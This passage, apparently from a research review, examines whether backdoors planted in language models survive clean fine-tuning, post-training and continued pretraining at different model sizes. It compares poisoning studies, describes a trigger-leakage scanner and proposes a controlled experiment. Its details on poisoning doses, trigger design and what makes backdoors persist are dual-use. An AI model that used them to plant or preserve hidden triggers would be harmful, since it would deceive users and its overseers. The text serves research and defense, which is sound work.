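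| Backdoor | 0.5 billion (Qwen) | 1 billion (Llama) | 1.5 billion (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trigger | 100% → 70% | 87% → 4% | 46% → 0% |
| Trigger chosen for initial success | 100% → 91% | 100% → 77% | 100% → 4% |
| Direct edit of the parameters | 69% → 48% | 49% → 53% | 53% → 54% |

The ordinary backdoor persisted best in the smallest model and vanished from the largest. It also started out weaker in the larger models, which might explain some of the difference. This is less clearly a problem in the second row, where every model started at 100%. There, the smallest model kept 91% of the backdoor and the largest only 4%. The models could still have differed in how firmly they had learned it, since models with the same 100% rate can have very different underlying probabilities.

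The third row shows the opposite trend. The smallest model kept about 70% of that backdoor, while the two larger ones kept all of it. So the direction of the trend depended on how the backdoor got into the model, even with the same models and the same clean data.

The models in this comparison differed in more than size. The 1-billion-parameter model is from the Llama family, which leaves only two sizes of Qwen. The triggers also differed in length, with 3 tokens for the smallest model, 15 for the Llama model and 10 for the largest. Cui and colleagues report a single figure for each combination, with no range over repeated runs. A fall from 91% to 4% is too large to dismiss as noise, but we can't be sure that the extra parameters caused it.

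The trend also disappeared with more training. After a second round on code and mathematics, with some sentiment examples mixed in, the backdoor in the second row worked 15% of the time in the smallest model, 29% in the middle one and 17% in the largest. The largest model's rate had been 4% after the first round, and it rose even though none of the new data contained the trigger. A tester who stopped after the first round would have concluded that the backdoor was almost gone from the largest model and that small models retain backdoors far better.

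An older comparison found hardly any effect of size. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), researchers planted a backdoor in a model that classified short film reviews, then trained it on 20,000 clean reviews from Yelp or Amazon. In FLAN-T5-large, which has about 780 million parameters, attack success fell from 99.6% to 65% after training on the Yelp reviews and to 59% after training on the Amazon ones. The paper describes the effect as similar in FLAN-T5-small, which is about a tenth as large.

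The same experiment shows how much retention can depend on a backdoor's initial strength. On reviews from three other collections, the trigger in FLAN-T5-large initially worked only about 35% of the time. After the same clean training, 16% to 33% of that success remained, compared with 59% to 65% on the original film reviews. Model size can't explain this difference, because both results come from the same model. If a backdoor starts out stronger in a larger model, that alone could raise retention.

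### A test that reaches 30 billion parameters

Tests of persistence across model sizes rarely go above 13 billion parameters. An exception is the study by Zhan and colleagues, which compared models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. In its main results, given earlier, every backdoor started at 100% success, and the 7-billion-parameter model had the highest backdoor success rate after later training.

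The main results came from prompts with the trigger at a random point in the agent's work. The researchers also tested the trigger at the earliest possible point, and they had run an earlier version of the whole experiment with the data split differently. The first figure in each table cell is the success rate after fine-tuning, and the second is the rate after reinforcement learning.

| Test | 3 billion | 7 billion | 30 billion |
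|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger at a random point | 8% → 7% | 20% → 20% | 7% → 8% |
| Trigger at the earliest point | 0% → 0% | 2% → 2% | 6% → 12% |
| Earlier data division, random point | 49% → 55% | 40% → 44% | – |

Success peaks at the middle size in the first row, rises with size in the second and falls with size in the third. A researcher who had run only the second test could have reported that larger models retain backdoors better, and that reinforcement learning then makes the problem worse. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so the gap between 49% and 40% could easily be chance, but the gap between 0% and 12% is less likely to be.

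Dividing the data differently affected the backdoor's survival more than changing the model's size did. In the 3-billion-parameter model, 49% of the backdoor survived fine-tuning under the earlier division and 8% under the later one, with the same training procedure. That 41-point difference is more than three times the largest gap between sizes in the main test. In the earlier division, some examples appeared in more than one of the datasets for installing the backdoor, fine-tuning and testing, although only a few did so in full. This overlap seems too small to explain the difference.

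The 30-billion-parameter model is also a doubtful example of a large model, because it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. If persistence depends on the number of parameters in use, it should behave like the 3-billion-parameter model, and in the main test their rates were 7% and 8%. The similarity may be a coincidence, particularly since the two differed when the trigger came early.

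Installing the backdoor had damaged this model as well. It solved 101 of 300 software tasks before installation and only 20 afterwards. The developer's clean training therefore started from a damaged model, and the backdoor might persist differently in an undamaged model of that size.

Two measurements taken before the clean training fit the main results better than model size does. The 7-billion-parameter model had the lowest loss on the planted response, about a quarter of the 3-billion-parameter model's, so its backdoor was the strongest even though all three models had a success rate of 100%. Its clean-data gradient also opposed the backdoor least. By the gradient explanation given earlier, both differences should help a backdoor survive, and this model kept the most of its backdoor. Three models are too few to establish this relationship. If it holds, a larger model will keep more of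 a backdoor only when its size happens to produce a stronger backdoor or a more favourable gradient. Neither the strength of the backdoor nor the favourability of the gradient rose steadily with size here.

### Continued pretraining on clean text

Continued pretraining on clean text weakened the German backdoor only slowly. In one experiment, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs* took a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model near the end of its 143,000-batch training run, trained it on five batches of poisoned text, and then returned to clean text. Attack success declined roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of clean steps.

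On a logarithmic curve, going from 100 to 1,000 steps removes as much of the backdoor as going from 10 to 100, so each further reduction takes more training. The test may exaggerate how slow removal is, because it used the learning rate from the end of pretraining, when updates are smallest. The paper's longest clean pretraining test lasted only about 3,000 steps, or some 6 billion tokens, around 2% of the amount used to train the model originally.

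Fine-tuning removed the backdoor more thoroughly in another of the paper's experiments. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, was first trained to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, then trained on harmless examples. After 100,000 harmless examples, attack success was close to zero, regardless of the number of poisoned examples used. The two experiments planted different behaviours at different stages, so they don't show that fine-tuning is always the better way to remove a backdoor.

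Each of these experiments used a single model size, so neither directly tests whether backdoors survive later training better in larger models. Testing this would require repeating the same decay measurement in several Pythia models of different sizes, starting with backdoors of equal strength.

### Removal with the trigger in the data

*Sleeper Agents*, an informal experiment on a personal website, tried to reproduce the January 2024 result in Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The backdoor made a model repeat a hostile phrase when the prompt contained a trigger. After one pass through 1,000 training examples, the models repeated the phrase in more than 95% of tests with the trigger. One pass through another 1,000 examples then removed the backdoor almost completely at every size.

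The paper tentatively concludes that resistance to removal appears only in models larger than these. The experiment can't support this, because the second set of examples paired the trigger with normal answers, and a developer can rarely train on the real trigger. The removal also worked on more than 99% of tests, which leaves almost no room for a difference between sizes. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether larger models would have kept more of the backdoor after ordinary clean training.

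The smallest model responded to the trigger less often than the larger ones and gave more false alarms, for example when a question contained a similar word. This is a modest sign that size affects how well a model learns a backdoor, but there was no sign that size affects whether the backdoor survives later training.

### Results by model size

The table lists these tests and the later training each used. "Rises" means more of the backdoor remained in larger models, whether or not they started with more.

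| Test | Parameters | Later training | Trend with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, prompt leakage | 604 million to 7 billion | Supervised fine-tuning and preference training | Rises |
| Zhang and colleagues, gibberish and jailbreak | 604 million to 7 billion | Supervised fine-tuning and preference training | None clear |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, same data | 0.6 to 4 billion | All three stages of post-training | Final success rises, but retention after fine-tuning shows no clear trend |
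| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, data growing with size | 0.6 to 4 billion | All three stages of post-training | None clear, with one run per size |
| Cui and colleagues, ordinary and chosen triggers | 0.5 to 1.5 billion | Clean training on the same task | Falls |
| Cui and colleagues, edited parameters | 0.5 to 1.5 billion | Clean training on the same task | Retention rises, then levels off |
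| *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* | About 80 and 780 million | Clean reviews from other websites | About the same |
| Zhan and colleagues | 3 to 30 billion | Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Depends on the trigger's position and the data |
| *Sleeper Agents* | 0.5 to 7 billion | Normal answers to the trigger itself | Almost complete removal at every size |
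| *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs* | 6.9 billion only | More pretraining on clean text | Not tested |

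## Whether the two trends have a common cause

Both trends might come from one property of larger models, which is that they hold on to rare material better. The argument has three premises:

1. A backdoor is a rare pairing of a trigger with a response, and a model stores it much as it stores a memorized passage.
2. Larger models store rare pairings after fewer exposures.
3. Later training on other data overwrites less in larger models.

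If all three are true, larger models should recite more of their training text and keep more of their backdoors. But the prediction about backdoors depends mainly on less overwriting, because learning from fewer exposures only makes a backdoor stronger when it is installed.

### Triggers that leak

The best evidence that models store backdoors like passages is that some of them recite their poisoned training examples. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, used this to build a scanner at Microsoft that looks for a backdoor without knowing its trigger or its response:

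1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, so the model writes the message itself. It does this with 510 different decoding settings.
2. It searches the outputs for fragments that keep recurring.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary questions and looks for signs of a trigger, such as answers that become unusually predictable.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious fragments and checks whether any of them drastically changes the model's answers.

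The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models that repeat a hostile phrase when triggered, and in 5 of 6 that write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In one group of 12 backdoored models, the outputs resembled poisoned training examples more closely than clean ones, although the training data contained equal numbers of each.

These models were an easy case, however. For the hostile phrase, half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, always at the start of the message. The pairing was therefore not rare, since the models saw it about 1,300 times in each pass through the data. They also had no later training that might have erased it.

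A model can also recite a poisoned message, including its trigger, without reciting the response paired with it. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama models, 68% of the leaked outputs contained the trigger but fewer than 1% contained the hostile phrase, even though the trigger produced the phrase every time in ordinary tests. Many outputs may have ended before the model's reply began.

Leakage didn't clearly increase with size either. The share of outputs that contained the trigger was 72% at 270 million parameters, 80% at 1.5 billion, 54% at about 4 billion, 68% at 8 billion and 95% at 14 billion. The models came from different families and needed different prompts, so this is weak evidence for or against an effect of size.

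A backdoor triggered by a meaning rather than a fixed string seems to leak much less. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model with a backdoor that responds to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated freely, only one related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about the title of the fourth book, which wouldn't have triggered it. The test used a single decoding setting and outputs of only 30 tokens, so a longer search might have found more.

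Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time. Exact storage could still explain this, because models can also complete many memorized passages from a shortened prompt. Some models also responded to different words with a similar meaning, which is harder to explain, because a model that had stored only the exact text shouldn't do that.

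### Unseen paths and stated rules

Results from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* suggest that a backdoor can be more general than a stored string. The trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name. After supervised fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the planted command on 92.2% of prompts with paths from the poisoned documents and on 92.0% of prompts with new paths. If it had memorized particular paths, it should have done better on the ones it had seen.

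But the new paths all contained the company's name too, so the model could have stored a short pairing between that name and the command. The command was also nearly always the same, and the model had to reproduce its web address exactly, which is verbatim memorization by any ordinary definition. The paper leaves open whether an attacker could plant an equally durable behaviour that doesn't consist of producing a fixed string.

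The other result is stronger evidence against the premise. Some poisoned documents showed examples of the trigger followed by the command, while others stated the rule in prose. After post-training, the documents stating the rule gave a success rate of 92.7% over 32 attempts in the largest model, compared with 3.2% for the examples. With the rare-string trigger, the rates were 10.5% and 0.0%. The examples are much more like a memorized passage, because the response follows the trigger as it does in the test. If models stored backdoors as passages, the examples should have worked at least as well as the stated rules.

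One possible reply is that the models memorized the examples and then lost them in post-training. This would preserve the comparison between backdoors and memorized passages but undermine the rest of the argument, because the planted text that most resembled a memorized passage would be the text that later training removed most easily.

Like backdoor learning, verbatim memorization isn't always the storage of an exact string. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) reports ten experiments run at once during the training of a single 1.5-billion-parameter model. In one, the model completed 74.4% of the test sequences word for word, although none of them had appeared verbatim in its training data. It had presumably seen close variants. So a model can piece together exact text from several sources, and memorizing a passage may differ from learning a backdoor only in degree. The comparison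 works best for a backdoor with a fixed trigger and a fixed response, and worst for one that depends on meaning.

### Fewer exposures

There is good evidence that larger models need fewer exposures to memorize a passage. Nguyen and colleagues found this even with random sequences. For backdoors, about 250 poisoned documents are enough at every model size. This seems to contradict the idea that larger models need fewer exposures, but the larger models were also trained on more clean text.

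A rough calculation shows how large the conflict is. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, an eightfold increase in parameters cut the exposures needed to a quarter, so the number needed was proportional to N^(−2/3). The largest model in the poisoning study had about 22 times as many parameters as the smallest. If poisoned documents followed the same rule, and clean text made no difference, the number needed would have fallen by a factor of

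22^(2/3) ≈ 8

It fell by at most 2.5, since 250 documents worked at every size and 100 worked at none.

Dilution could explain the gap. The largest model was trained on about 22 times as much text as the smallest, and the Hubble experiments showed that extra text can weaken memorization. For dilution to reduce the advantage from 8 to 2.5, each doubling of the clean data would have to raise the number of documents needed by about 29%. An effect of that size could easily have gone undetected in the pretraining study, but the formula from the same researchers' fine-tuning experiments implies an increase of only about 2% per doubling.

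A simpler explanation is that the two tasks require different amounts of information. A model has to store hundreds of tokens to recite a long book passage, but to write gibberish after a trigger, it only has to recognize the trigger and stop writing sensibly. Even a small model may learn something that simple so quickly that extra parameters hardly help. The software-agent backdoor required more information, and it became much stronger with size when every model trained on the same data. The premise is therefore plausible for complicated backdoors, but the number of documents needed for a simple one gives it little support.

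### Less overwriting

The classic evidence that larger models forget less comes from image recognition. In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) pretrained models on about 14 million images, then taught each model to recognize five kinds of object, such as aeroplanes and cats, followed by five others, such as dogs and ships. A model with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first group while learning the second, whereas one with 86.7 million parameters lost less than 0.5%.

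Larger models also start out more accurate, which might explain some of the difference. To check this, Ramasesh and colleagues stopped the first stage of fine-tuning early, so that the pretrained models were only as accurate as models without pretraining. The pretrained models still forgot less, and the larger ones forgot least. Among models without pretraining, size made no clear difference to forgetting. One likely reason large pretrained models forget less is that they represent categories more separately, so changing how they represent one category disturbs the others less.

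A backdoor planted in pretraining is more like the pretraining task itself than the first of two later tasks. Ramasesh and colleagues measured how well models still did the pretraining task after fine-tuning on other images. The table gives the share of accuracy that remained, calculated from their results.

| Model | Parameters | After training on animals and vehicles | After training on house numbers |
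|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 5.7 million | 68% | 3% |
| Vision transformer | 19.6 million | 87% | 21% |
| Vision transformer | 86.7 million | 90% | 63% |
| ResNet | 14.0 million | 33% | Under 0.1% |
| ResNet | 62.6 million | 47% | 0.6% |

Larger models kept more in both families, which supports the premise. But the type of model and the later data mattered at least as much as size. The larger ResNet lost almost everything after training on house numbers, while a vision transformer with less than a third as many parameters kept a fifth. If backdoors behave similarly, a trend with size in one training setup may be weak evidence about another.

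The evidence for language models is more limited. Ramasesh and colleagues trained models with 57 million to 8.6 billion parameters on film reviews and then on Wikipedia. The larger models had higher combined accuracy on the two. But larger models predict both kinds of text better to begin with, so they would probably have scored higher even if they had forgotten as much as the smaller ones. The researchers call this test preliminary.

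Other research on forgetting is mixed. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) found that widening a network greatly reduces forgetting. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) cites an earlier result in which longer training removed the advantage of larger networks. Its own experiments suggest that the effect of size depends on how much a network changes its internal features during training. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, models forgot their first set of random sequences after training for equally long on a second set. Post-training is much shorter than pretraining, so it may cause less forgetting.

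The theory of interference described earlier doesn't easily apply to post-training either. It depends on common tasks producing only weak updates, but post-training teaches the model new behavior, such as answering as an assistant, so the updates may be strong at every model size. Also, the rare task kept appearing during training in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, whereas a trigger never appears during clean post-training.

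### Resistance to fine-tuning

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models are elastic, meaning that after fine-tuning moves a model away from its pretrained behaviour, a little further fine-tuning makes it revert. They report that this tendency increases with model size and with the amount of pretraining data. If it also preserved backdoors, it would explain the claimed increase in backdoor persistence with model size.

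Their theory treats a model as a program that compresses several datasets at once. When new data disturb the model, its fit to each of the old datasets gets worse by an amount inversely proportional to that dataset's size:

size of dataset A × loss of fit to A ≈ size of dataset B × loss of fit to B

For example, if the pretraining text is 1,000 times as large as the safety data, the model's fit to the safety data deteriorates about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining text. This relationship doesn't include the number of parameters, so the claim about model size rests on experiments by Ji and colleagues, who leave the exact dependence on parameter count to later work.

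The theory probably doesn't explain why backdoors persist. In the pretraining study, 250 poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. If we treat them as a separate dataset, the formula implies that the model's fit to them should deteriorate about 600,000 times as much as its fit to everything else. Some backdoors do survive post-training, so dataset size can't be all that matters. The formula also leaves out whether the new data contain the trigger, which matters a great deal for a backdoor.

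Elasticity might instead predict opposite trends for backdoors planted at different stages. If larger models tend more strongly to return to their pretrained behaviour, they should keep more of a backdoor from pretraining and less of one added by fine-tuning. Some of the results in the previous section fit this pattern. The software-agent backdoor and prompt leakage came from pretraining, and both ended up stronger in larger models. Two of the backdoors that Cui and colleagues added after pretraining persisted best in their smallest model. But the January 2024 study also installed its backdoors by fine-tuning, and they persisted better in larger models. Elasticity therefore can't explain all the results, and there are too few comparisons to tell whether it explains any.

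The premise that larger models overwrite less of what they have learned is the weakest of the three. Larger models often retain general skills better, but the argument requires them to retain a rare pairing through post-training, and direct tests of backdoors have given conflicting results on this. Even the software-agent experiments showed no clear trend in retention after supervised fine-tuning.

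### Memorized text after post-training

Post-training seems to hide memorized text more than it erases it. An assistant normally answers a request instead of continuing the text it is given, and developers may also train it to refuse to recite books. Ordinary prompts therefore draw much less memorized text from an assistant than from a base model. But the text is often still in the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite work in which researchers used an unusual prompt to make early versions of ChatGPT recite long stretches of training data. The commercial models that reproduced up to 96% of the first Harry Potter novel had also been post-trained.

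These examples don't show how much memorized text post-training erased, because the researchers couldn't test the same commercial models before and after post-training. The examples also involve text that a model may have seen many times, such as a famous novel. Text from a document that appeared only once could be much easier to erase.

The evidence on backdoors is more varied. Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor from the software-repair agents, but it revealed the backdoor in the agents that had a planted command. A tester who knows the trigger already has the right prompt, so a model's failure to respond to it is stronger evidence of a real loss than an assistant's failure to recite a book when asked.

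This difference is a reason to doubt that post-training affects memorization and backdoors in the same way, but it isn't proof. The memorized novels and the backdoors differ in how many times the model saw them, at what stage it learned them, and how much training followed. A fair comparison would have to match all three.

### Testing both in the same models

Bordt and Pawelczyk came closest to such a comparison. They tested memorization and replicated two pretraining backdoors in the same training runs, using models with 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The effects of their ten experiments generally grew with model size, although the prompt-leakage backdoor already worked in the smallest model. They also took a partly trained model, trained it briefly on the data from one experiment at a time, and found no sign that this changed the results of the others, though this check didn't suit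 their test of verbatim completion. Researchers can therefore probably study both behaviours in one model without much interference. But Bordt and Pawelczyk studied pretraining, so their comparison across sizes doesn't measure how much of either behaviour remains after post-training.

A direct test would add that stage:

1. Train at least four sizes of one model family on the same text.
2. Plant random passages and harmless backdoors in the text, with the same range of exposures for both. Some backdoors would produce a fixed sentence and others a switch to German. Leave out some passages and triggers at random as controls.
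3. Measure the probability of each passage and each planted response after pretraining, and again at intervals during clean post-training.
4. Compare retention across sizes only among items that started with about the same probability.

If larger models kept more of both the passages and the backdoors, the common-cause argument would pass its most important test. If they kept more of the passages but not of the backdoors, the argument would fail at the point where post-training begins. If they kept no more of either when the starting probabilities were equal, stronger installation would be enough to explain why some studies find that larger models retain more of a backdoor. Comparing the two kinds of backdoor would also test the analogy with memorized passages, because the fixed sentences should behave more like passages than the switch to German does.

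Memorization and backdoor persistence might have separate causes even if both rose with model size, just as children's height and vocabulary both increase with age. The researchers would therefore need to change memorization without changing size, for example by training a second set of models with Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the loss. The backdoor that switches the model to German would suit this test better than one that produces a fixed sentence, because Goldfish loss would directly interfere with learning the sentence. If recall of the passages collapsed and the German backdoor weakened too, memorization and the backdoor would probably share a mechanism. If the backdoor instead stayed as strong and persistent as before, they would not share the mechanism that Goldfish loss disrupts.
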